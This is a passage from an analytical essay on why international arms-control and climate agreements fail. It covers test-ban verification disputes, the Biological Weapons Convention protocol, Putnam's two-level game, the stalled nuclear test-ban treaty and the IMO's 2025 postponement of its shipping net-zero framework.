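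Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, an American research institute, then worked out how a cheat could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock permanently deforms the rock around it and sends out strong waves. If the cavity is large enough, the rock flexes and springs back instead. Latter calculated that this could make the seismic signal as much as 300 times weaker. An official American panel thought the reduction in apparent yield would probably be about tenfold.

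Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade one. They refused to consider the Hardtack data because the Americans had used different seismometers from those in the experts' report. They also made better objections, pointing out that only two of the eight explosions had produced usable signals and that the Americans had included readings from distances where seismic waves are naturally weak, which made the explosions look smaller. The Soviet experts eventually accepted Latter's theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

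Both findings raised the minimum level of inspection that the United States would accept. Neither changed what inspectors would see in the Soviet Union.

#### Bargaining over the number of inspections

The two sides also argued over who would run the posts. According to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a press report from February 1959, Soviet delegates wanted each country's own citizens to staff the posts on its soil. They asked how they could trust foreigners not to defame their country. Western delegates regarded international staff as the only real guarantee.

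In February 1960 the United States gave up its demand to inspect every suspicious event. It proposed instead to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 and to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit in March, on condition that all sides also suspend smaller tests, but it did not accept an inspection quota.

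| Period | Western proposal for inspections in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every suspicious event that remained unidentified | Case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | About 20 a year | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| August 1962 | Fewer than an earlier proposal of 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 to 3 a year |

The dispute covered the rules for each visit as well as the number of visits, because the rules could determine whether a visit was useful. In 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed that inspectors could visit an event only if stations located it within an area of 200 square kilometres, and not if it lay more than 60 kilometres deep. An American test in New Mexico in December 1961 took place outside the area that this rule would have allowed inspectors to search. Seismologists also estimated the explosion's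 depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres, so they would have classified it as an earthquake.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more flexible. The Soviet Union offered to admit sealed automatic seismographs, known as black boxes. American officials thought as few as seven might be enough, and Soviet negotiators agreed to three. The private talks ended on 31 January 1963 without a deal on the boxes or the inspections.

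That July, after a last American attempt at a comprehensive ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for the partial ban. It covered tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea but not underground, and provided for no inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms this was a closed deal, and it left out underground tests, which seemed to need inspectors. The ban on tests in outer space fits the theory less well. An American panel had reported in 1962 that such tests would be difficult to detect, so the theory can explain the ban only if the three governments saw little to gain from cheating there.

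#### What seismologists learned later

The American demand rested on estimates that turned out to be badly wrong. Richards and Zavales recount that by the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the Soviet Union and China had about zero earthquakes a year that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion, not 100 to 500. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated what a network could detect. Seismologists had also found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions. When both send equally large waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake sends much stronger waves along the surface. James Brune and colleagues published evidence of this in June 1963, too late to affect the talks.

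Nobody built the network that the experts designed in 1958, but it would have worked about ten times better than the United States said in 1963 that it needed. The American minimum number of inspections was therefore much too high. With accurate estimates, American officials might have accepted the two or three inspections on offer, or none. The theory requires only that governments believe the two requirements conflict, so the error doesn't refute it. But the error means that research on detection can sometimes remove an obstacle that looks political.

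### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspection system. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts studied whether verification was scientifically and technically feasible. The group examined 21 measures and concluded that none would be enough alone, though some combinations could help. A special conference of the parties then set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995.

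Biology is a hard case for both requirements. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, and a plant can switch between the two and clean up quickly, so inspectors would need close access. But the same buildings often hold valuable commercial secrets, and a country's programme of defence against germ weapons will contain knowledge of that country's weaknesses. The draft protocol combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. Its supporters wanted any government considering a violation to doubt that it could hide one, though they did not expect inspectors to catch every cheat.

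Pharmaceutical companies were central to the dispute because many of the declared sites would be theirs. During the 1990s several governments, including Britain's, held trial visits at commercial plants to see whether hosts could satisfy visitors without giving away trade secrets. The governments generally reported that hosts could do so if they controlled access, for example by covering equipment or refusing samples. The main American trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, continued to oppose routine visits to plants that nobody suspected, but was more willing to accept investigations based on specific evidence, with strong safeguards.

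The companies' concern goes beyond Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which exposure matters because it helps a rival in a war or an arms race. The theft of a production process may not change the military balance, but it still harms the firm, which can press its government to refuse the inspections.

#### The American rejection

The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text in the spring of 2001. It ran to 210 pages, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that when the group met in July, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the text as the basis for a final decision.

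On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, turned down the draft protocol. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, he also argued that visits could expose commercial secrets in the United States with "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at guilty sites elsewhere. American officials also thought the draft endangered export controls on sensitive materials (Kellerhals, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, 2001). Mahley added that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". Rissanen, in *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001), called this a rejection of both the draft and any further negotiation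 of a protocol.

Mahley's two main arguments were that the proposed visits were too weak to deter cheating and too intrusive to be safe, which matches the second row of the table above. If both claims were true, changing the visits could not have helped, since stronger ones would expose more and weaker ones would find even less. His critics disputed the first claim. At a congressional hearing earlier that month, James Leonard, a former American arms negotiator, conceded that the protocol was imperfect but argued that completing it would make the United States safer. His view appears in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), a State Department publication of Mahley's testimony.

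*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the other states could have finished the protocol by themselves but had decided against it by early August. Delegates spoke of not wanting to "do a Kyoto", a reference to the climate treaty that other countries were completing without the United States. The dispute then moved to the convention's review conference, where the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate on the last day, in December 2001. Other delegations would not agree, and the conference adjourned for a year. The parties later settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects, and the group never resumed its negotiations.

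#### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The parties returned to compliance and verification in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reported on 1 November that the convention's 189 parties still had no independent body to verify compliance.

Much of the recent work concerns less intrusive measures. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on scientific advice and practical tools for the convention. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argued in late November that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, and risks that AI makes possible. Covering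 more threats could make verification harder to agree on, since each new kind of site contains different secrets.

### Is secrecy a pretext?

A government that dislikes a limit for other reasons can say that inspectors would spy. Outsiders cannot easily test this claim without seeing the secrets. Better evidence comes from what officials said in private and how they reacted to offers of less intrusive inspection.

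Some of the evidence supports the suspicion of insincerity, and it suggests that American demands for inspection could be as insincere as Soviet refusals. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, from the period when officials were absorbing the Hardtack data, records the argument that the United States would be "in a far better public relations position" if the talks broke down over controls than over the link to wider disarmament. Time magazine later observed that the main aim at Geneva sometimes seemed to be to blame the other side for failure. Coe and Vaynman accept that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse them.

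Other private records show real fear of exposure. In recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, captured by American forces, officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. A top-secret paper for the American arms control agency in 1963 concluded that the main Soviet worry about test-ban inspections was military, since access to Soviet territory might help the United States find targets for a first strike on Soviet forces. There was no obvious reason to flatter Moscow in such a paper, though its account of Soviet motives was inferred from outside.

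The Soviet response to less intrusive offers was mixed. Moscow accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica in 1959, where it had few secrets to protect, and later offered black boxes and a few inspections at home. This suggests that it objected to exposing secrets rather than to inspection itself. But in 1962 it rejected an American plan to hold most inspections in a part of Siberia with few earthquakes and only a few inspections in the Soviet heartland. A government worried only about military secrets should have found that plan easier to accept than the earlier ones.

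The record is mixed partly because people within a government can have different motives. In the 1980s, according to memoirs and Politburo records that Coe and Vaynman cite, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed missile inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and had given them military secrecy as a pretext. The leaders then dropped their own opposition, although the military secrets had not changed.

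The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol is harder to judge. A government worried only about secrets might have asked for amendments, and Mahley asked for none. His claim that the visits were both useless and dangerous would justify asking for none, but it would also suit an administration that didn't want a protocol. In their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Coe and Vaynman quote, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that the United States also opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. By then it had learned of the enormous Soviet programme and had the most to gain from inspections in Russia. Because the United States raised the same objection under different presidents, and did so even when it meant giving up that gain, the objection is unlikely to have been only an excuse.

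Support for Tóth's text may have been weaker than it looked. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported suspicions among delegates that some governments had rushed to endorse it to "score cheap points" before the expected American refusal. Some states were also pressing demands that would have weakened the convention, and they might have blocked a final text if the United States had stayed. The talks ended when they did because the United States objected to inspection, but they might have failed anyway.

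Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, warns against starting with the problem of proving compliance without helping spies, because other questions come before it. The test-ban talks support his warning. Richards and Zavales recount that by early 1963 a comprehensive ban apparently would have lacked enough support in Congress even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition arises partly from the same problem, because if inspections didn't help spies, the two sides could adopt whatever level of inspection satisfied the most sceptical senator. Their reply accounts for opponents who feared Soviet cheating, but not for Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist, who urged the Senate to reject even the partial treaty because he wanted the United States to keep testing in the atmosphere.

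## Explanation three: governments cannot carry their legislatures and successors

The first two explanations treat each state as a single decision-maker, but the officials who negotiate a limit usually need approval from others at home and may leave office long before the promise expires. On this view, a government can want a limit, trust its rivals and accept inspectors, and still be unable to adopt the limit or keep it in force.

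### The two-level game

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader as negotiating at two tables. Foreign negotiators sit at one, which he calls Level I. Legislators, government agencies and interest groups sit at the other, Level II, and must approve any agreement the leader reaches abroad. They can only accept or reject it, because any amendment would reopen the international talks.

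Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of all agreements that would win approval at home. A treaty is possible only if all the parties' win-sets overlap.

Suppose Avaria and one neighbour are negotiating a cap on Avaria's deep-sea mining machines. Avaria's legislature has nine members, and each will vote for any cap at or above a personal minimum. The minimums are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 15 machines. The neighbour's legislature will approve any cap up to 12.

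| Approval rule in Avaria | Votes needed | Lowest cap that passes | Caps that both sides would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 of 9 | 8 | 8 to 12 |
| Two thirds | 6 of 9 | 10 | 10 to 12 |
| Near-unanimity | 8 of 9 | 13 | None |

If the negotiators settle in the middle of the range, Avaria gets 10 machines under a simple majority rule and 11 under a two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule helps Avaria's negotiator, who can truthfully say that a cap of nine would never pass. American officials used this argument in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the rule is so strict that Avaria needs eight votes, no cap would be acceptable to both sides.

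A small win-set also makes it more likely that a small change in the legislature will defeat a signed treaty. Suppose the neighbour bargains well and the two governments sign a treaty with a cap of 10 machines, which would get exactly six votes. Before the vote, an election replaces the member whose minimum was 10 with one whose minimum is 14. The treaty now gets five votes out of nine, which is a majority but not two thirds. Avaria's government has to back out of a deal it still wants. A cap of 11 would pass in both countries, but the governments would have to negotiate again to get it.

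Putnam calls this involuntary defection. In voluntary defection, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a party could keep its promise but gains by breaking it. Involuntary defection requires either a misjudgement of what will pass or a change between signature and vote, because negotiators who knew a treaty would fail would never submit it. Misjudgement is common. Putnam found that the negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries.

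The fear of a failed vote can also stop a deal. If the neighbour must spend 3 on preparations before Avaria votes, and the ratified treaty is worth 8 to it, the spending is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is above 37.5%. Putnam adds that the neighbour may exaggerate its doubts to get better terms.

#### What makes a win-set small

Voters and legislators who lose little when talks fail can demand more from an agreement. Putnam therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they make.

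The kind of disagreement at home also affects the size of the win-set. On arms limits, the main division is usually between hawks and doves. Nobody in Avaria complains that a treaty restricts the neighbour too much, so opposition comes from one side and shrinks the win-set. On other issues, a division can enlarge it. In Putnam's example, 45% of constituents would accept only deal A, 45% only deal B, and 10% either. Each deal then has 55% support, so a leader could get either one approved. If 90% would accept only A, B would fail. The advantage of being divided depends on the approval rule, however, since 55% isn't enough for either deal under a two-thirds rule.

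### Promises that successors inherit

Even after ratification, a treaty depends on later governments keeping a promise they did not make. If a party hostile to the treaty has a 40% chance of winning each election, it has only about a 22% chance (0.6³) of losing three in a row.

Turnover can also encourage leaders to sign. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model governments that want their successors to protect the environment but would rather not pay for it themselves. A treaty lets today's government tie the hands of tomorrow's. The strength of this motive depends on

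**β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b,**

where p is the chance that the party now in power will hold power later, Δ is the extra value a party puts on money that it gets to spend itself, and b measures the benefit of polluting. If β is 1, a government agrees with its successors about what they should do. The lower β is, the more it wants to bind them.

In the model, the number of countries in a stable treaty can be at most

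**2 + √[1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²],**

where γ is the harm that a unit of pollution does at home and ε is the harm that it does in each other country. With no disagreement between governments, the maximum is three members. If p is 0.5 and Δ/b is 0.4, β is 0.8. The maximum then rises to eight for pollution that does ten times as much harm at home as in each other country, but it stays at three for pollution that harms every country equally, as greenhouse gases do in the model. The desire to bind successors therefore adds few members when most of the benefit of restraint goes to foreigners.

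These figures assume that the treaty is binding. Where members can enforce it only by retaliating, Harstad and Kessler find that governments defect if they are too biased towards the present, because the retaliation comes later. Frequent changes of power can therefore make governments both more eager to sign a treaty and more likely to break it.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The partial test ban of 1963 left underground testing legal. In 1994, governments began negotiating a complete ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity. India had rejected the text, objecting that it set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm and that the treaty could not enter into force without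 India's ratification.

Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September. India could no longer block adoption, but it could still keep the treaty from taking effect, because the text requires ratification by 44 named states, including India. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, describes them as the countries that had nuclear technology when the treaty was negotiated.

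Such a clause increases the risk of involuntary defection. If each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 64%. The chances are not independent, since a government can cite another's delay to justify its own, which makes a chain of delays more likely.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. By August 2026 it had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but it lacked nine of the 44 ratifications required for it to take effect. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed or ratified, and Russia has revoked its ratification.

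#### The Senate vote of October 1999

The United States signed in September 1996, and President Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate a year later. Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, complained that opponents had refused to hold hearings for two years and then demanded a vote within a week. The hearings took place on 5–7 October. According to the Arms Control Association, they focused on whether the United States could detect cheating by others and keep its own weapons reliable without testing them.

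Opponents' case on reliability drew heavily on a letter in which six former secretaries of defence, from both parties, predicted that confidence in the American stockpile would "inevitably decline" over the decades and that deterrence would weaken with it (quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Speech*). The administration answered that its Stockpile Stewardship Program, which relies on simulations, could replace explosive tests.

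Both sides also cited India and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests. One opponent, in the debate record published by govinfo, the government's document service, said the tests proved that a ban could not stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and called the treaty a form of unilateral disarmament. A supporter in the same record accepted that neither verification nor the stewardship programme was perfect, but argued that the United States had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons and would be safer if everyone's testing, including its own, were limited.

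By the day of the vote, supporters knew they would lose. International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999), a US government news report, says that leading members of both parties tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001. Some opponents, including the Republican John Warner, also wanted to avoid an outright rejection because of the message it would send abroad. The effort failed, and on 13 October the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans voted in favour, and the treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, according to International Information Programs. Dannheisser's *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (1999) notes that it was the first arms control agreement of the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected.

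This is a clear case of involuntary defection, because the president wanted the treaty and asked the Senate to approve it, but the Senate refused. The treaty would have failed even under a simple majority rule, so the two-thirds rule alone doesn't explain the result. Putnam's point about the cost of failure explains it better. The United States had not tested since 1992, and Warner himself said there was no technical urgency to resume. Senators could therefore reject a permanent ban without expecting new American tests to follow.

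Democrats gained control of the Senate in 2001, though with far fewer than 67 seats. The new president, George W. Bush, did not want to ratify the treaty, and because the president makes the final decision, even a favourable Senate vote would probably not have been enough.

#### Russia revokes its ratification

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Russian leaders said they were matching the position of the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remained a signatory, and because the treaty was not in force, the promise it reneged on did not yet fully bind it.

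Neither domestic opposition nor a change of leader explains this reversal well, because Vladimir Putin was president in both years and the Russian parliament supported him both times. The commitment problem explains it better, since Moscow had accepted a limit that its main rival had not. The Senate's vote may still have contributed by giving Russia an unequal position to complain about.

#### Threats to test, and what sensors can detect

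On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others missile tests, and later statements by his vice-president and defence secretary did not settle the question. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

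The dispute sharpened on 6 February 2026, when an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and of hiding explosions in large underground cavities (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*), the muffling method Latter had worked out during the test-ban talks of the 1950s. China denied the accusation and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

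The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified by early 2026. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). On the day in question, it recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, near China's former test site. Floyd said they were far below the 500-tonne level, so the network's data alone could not establish their cause. The Norwegian research foundation NORSAR examined its own recordings and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

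Muffling makes small tests even harder to identify. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, estimated that exploding a device in a cavity in hard rock reduces its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-tonne test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. Networks can sometimes detect explosions that small at known test sites, where they have records of earlier tests for comparison, but a signal that faint may not show whether the explosion was nuclear.

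On-site inspections could settle many such disputes, and the treaty allows them at short notice. But *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) explains that they can begin only once the treaty enters into force. Opponents in 1999 doubted that anyone could verify the ban, and their vote helped to block the best way to verify it. The failure to ratify has therefore made the fear of cheating worse.

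The United States has since looked for substitutes. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment with conventional explosives meant to make muffled nuclear tests easier to detect. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, report that the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits that same month, October 2026.

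Even so, governments have mostly observed the ban. Countries conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. In the United States, this restraint depends on each president's choice, so a successor could abandon it. But Congress may now protect it. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said in October 2026 that a president who wanted to test would face substantial opposition in Congress.

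### The Kyoto Protocol

The US Senate stated its conditions for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for developed countries, before anyone signed it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set targets for developed countries without commitments for developing ones.

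In Putnam's theory, this should have strengthened the American negotiators, who could prove that their win-set was small. But governments had already agreed in 1995 that the new targets would apply only to developed countries, and developing countries held to that agreement. The protocol adopted in December 1997 did not meet the Senate's condition. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001, President Bush announced that he opposed the protocol, and the United States withdrew its support.

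Kyoto is a weaker example of involuntary defection than the test ban. The American negotiators could hardly have misjudged a unanimous Senate, and the other governments knew about the resolution too. They may have hoped that opinion would change before a vote. The withdrawal in 2001 was a successor's choice, since Bush shared the Senate's objections and did not want to ratify.

### Is the legislature an excuse?

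A leader who dislikes a deal can sign it for the praise and blame the legislature when it fails. Putnam recognised that a negotiator might pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. If outsiders cannot tell the difference, the theory can seem to explain even withdrawals that the leader chose.

One test of whether a defection was involuntary is whether the leader turned down a compromise that would have passed. President Woodrow Wilson appears to have done so with the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. The Senate's rejection of the treaty looks like involuntary defection because Wilson had campaigned across the country for it, but Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80% of senators would have approved it with certain reservations, and that Britain and France would have accepted these. Wilson refused the reservations, even though he could not get the treaty through the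 Senate without them.

A leader's effort to win votes also helps show whether the leader wants the agreement, because one who wants only an excuse has no reason to bargain for them. President Jimmy Carter offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaty through. The Clinton administration sent senior officials to argue for the nuclear test ban treaty but never asked the Senate to approve the Kyoto Protocol. A leader who never asks may want an excuse, or may not want to put political effort into a vote that is certain to fail.

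The excuse of domestic opposition is weak where the executive controls the legislature. Putnam observes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly claim that domestic pressure prevents a deal. China's leaders could have ratified the test ban at any time since 1996. Of the nine missing ratifications, the American one is the best case for involuntary defection, but that explanation fits 1999 much better than the years under presidents who opposed the treaty.

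Every negotiator gains by claiming that the legislature is difficult, so a warning given in advance is weak evidence that it is. The warning becomes convincing when the leader says what would pass and then delivers it. At Bonn in 1978, Carter persuaded the German chancellor that he could not free American oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the bargain first. Carter could then have backed out, but American prices reached world levels by October 1981.

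The distinction also affects what the other parties should do. If a government wants a limit but cannot get it approved, the other parties can help by offering something its undecided legislators value, even if the offer is worth little to the country as a whole. If the government does not want the limit, winning over its legislators won't help.

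## Explanation four: opponents change votes between rounds

Votes in an international body can shift between rounds, just as they can in a legislature. A coalition that wins one vote has to hold together until the next, and an opponent can break it by getting only the weakest supporters to withdraw. The opponent can threaten them, pay them, or offer a procedural motion that lets them withdraw support without voting against the text. On this view, a government reneges because someone has changed the consequences of its vote, even though the limit itself is the same.

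### The price of breaking a coalition

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rivals who bid for votes one after the other. The second bidder needs to buy only the cheapest votes that will change the result, so a bare majority is easy to overturn. The first bidder may therefore spend less by building a larger coalition than the rules require.

Suppose the twelve coastal states from the deep-sea mining example vote on their treaty, which needs eight votes to pass. Avaria and two allies oppose it. If it failed, the nine supporters would lose 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 respectively, or 45 in total. Avaria can defeat the treaty by turning two supporters, and the two with the least to lose would together cost little more than 3. If the supporters had first won over Avaria's two allies, so that each of them also stood to lose 3 if the treaty failed, Avaria would have to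 turn four states at a total cost of about 9.

A motion to postpone the vote needs seven votes, so Avaria and its two allies would have to win over four supporters, instead of the two needed to defeat the treaty. But a supporter that agrees to a delay may still get the treaty later. If each supporter loses a quarter as much from delay as from defeat, four votes for delay cost about 2.5, which is less than the cost of two votes for defeat.

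Avaria could also use threats. Schelling observed that a threat, unlike a promise, doesn't have to be carried out if it succeeds. If Avaria promises money for votes and wins, it has to pay, but if it threatens to close its ports and wins, it can leave them open.

These threats usually rely on issue linkage, which means tying one subject to another, such as port access to a vote about fuel. Linkage changes which supporters are most likely to give way, because even a government that cares a great deal about the limit may do so if it depends on the opponent for trade or security.

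Evidence that states pay for votes is mostly indirect. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) examines aid to countries that served temporary terms on the UN Security Council. American aid to a country rose by 59% while it held a seat, and by more in years of major diplomatic events. This suggests that the United States was paying for influence, but it doesn't prove that any government changed its vote in return.

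### What the Net-Zero Framework would require of ships

In the shipping negotiations, countries changed their votes in public. In 2023 the International Maritime Organization's members unanimously agreed to bring shipping emissions to net zero "by or around" 2050, with checkpoints of 20–30% cuts by 2030 and 70–80% by 2040, compared with 2008. The strategy called for a technical measure and an economic one without specifying either, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). For the technical measure, EU countries proposed a fuel standard modelled on their own. For the economic measure, governments suggested emissions trading, a flat levy and combinations, while the United States and some others rejected any scheme in which a UN body collected money.

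The resulting draft, the Net-Zero Framework, covers ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions. It limits the greenhouse gases a ship may emit per unit of energy, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel. The limit tightens over time.

Each ship faces a strict target and a more lenient one. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, ships pay $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for missing the strict target and $380 per tonne for emissions above the lenient one. Ships that do better than required earn surplus units they can sell to others. The charges go into a fund that rewards low-emission ships and helps developing countries cope with climate change. One estimate put the revenue at $11–12 billion a year between 2028 and 2030.

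Suppose a ship burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, which provides about 400 million megajoules, and emits 93 grams per megajoule. With invented targets of 90 and 78 grams, it would owe $380 a tonne on 1,200 tonnes of emissions and $100 a tonne on another 4,800, or $936,000 altogether. That would add 19% to its fuel bill at the September 2025 fuel oil price of about $484 a tonne. Sustainable methanol then cost nearly four times as much as fuel oil for the same energy, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). The charge in this example is far too small to make methanol worth buying without the fund's rewards or a much lower methanol price.

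Compliance checks would build on the fuel-use reports that ships already send to the IMO, which more than 30,000 ships submitted for 2025. The framework would add certificates for the emissions from making each fuel, and an IMO registry for the intensity data. A ship without valid MARPOL certificates cannot get insurance or bank loans, so owners have a strong reason to comply even when their ships call at countries outside the treaty. Opponents objected mainly to the framework's cost and its fund, rather than to the risk of secret cheating or to intrusive inspectors.

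### The majority of April 2025

The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee took up the draft in April 2025. The United States withdrew from the talks midway through the week and urged others to follow. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez had indicated that he didn't want to push the measure through by majority vote, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, but Saudi Arabia called for one. The committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. It needed 40 votes to pass, according to the *MPRA Committee minutes* (2025) of IMCA, an association of marine contractors.

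Adoption was harder because it required two thirds of the votes cast by parties to the relevant annex. If the 79 states that voted yes or no in April had all been eligible and had voted the same way again, the framework would have needed 53 votes and had ten to spare. The table shows what opponents would have had to change.

| Way to stop the framework | Minimum change from the April vote |
|---|---|
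| Defeat adoption by turning supporters | 11 switch from yes to no |
| Defeat adoption by recruiting abstainers | 16 of the 24 vote no |
| Postpone the vote by turning supporters | 24 switch to the opponents' side |

The opponents could therefore have defeated the framework without changing any supporter's vote. The April vote also put each government's position on record, so the opponents knew whom to approach.

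### The American campaign and the October meeting

The United States lobbied through the summer. On 10 October, four days before the adoption meeting opened, the secretaries of state, energy and transportation jointly rejected the framework and listed measures they might take if it passed. S&P Global reports that these included higher port fees, sanctions, investigations into anticompetitive practices, and barring ships from American ports. The United States also threatened tariffs, visa restrictions on sailors and sanctions on individual officials. President Trump wrote on 16 October that the United States would not adhere to the scheme "in any way, shape, or form".

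Much of the pressure was private. Delegates from a Pacific island state told Dialogue Earth that senior American officials had pressed several Pacific governments to withdraw their support. Anita Mäkinen, one of Finland's delegates, said the lobbying was aimed at small islands and at "big flag states", where owners register large numbers of ships. Both targets fit the theory, because small islands depend on larger states in many ways, and large flag states can help block an amendment even after adoption if the parties opposing it hold half the world's tonnage.

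Supporters could have offered wavering governments more than they did. Shipowners feared paying both the new charge and the EU's existing one. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* reports that participants had expected the EU to say it would align its rules to prevent double payment, but the EU said only that it would review them. In cash.ch's *Klimaschutz-Paket für die Schifffahrt vorerst gescheitert*, Martin Kröger, the head of the German shipowners' association, complained that the EU had been too quiet and had completely underestimated the shift in mood among some states.

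#### The motion to adjourn

On Friday 17 October, the last day, the committee was due to vote first on changing the acceptance procedure and then on adoption, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Brazil asked for the adoption vote. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for twelve months, arguing that the organisation could not adopt the framework as "a divided house". According to the environmental group Seas At Risk, the IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion takes precedence over a substantive one. So the committee voted on the delay first and did not reach the vote on adoption.

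Reports differ on where the motion came from. The Maritime Executive attributes the vote to a suggestion by the IMO's Secretariat. Herbert Engineering and *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) both trace the idea to Singapore and say Saudi Arabia brought it to a vote. S&P Global and several other outlets name only Saudi Arabia. Most likely, Singapore suggested the adjournment and Saudi Arabia formally requested it.

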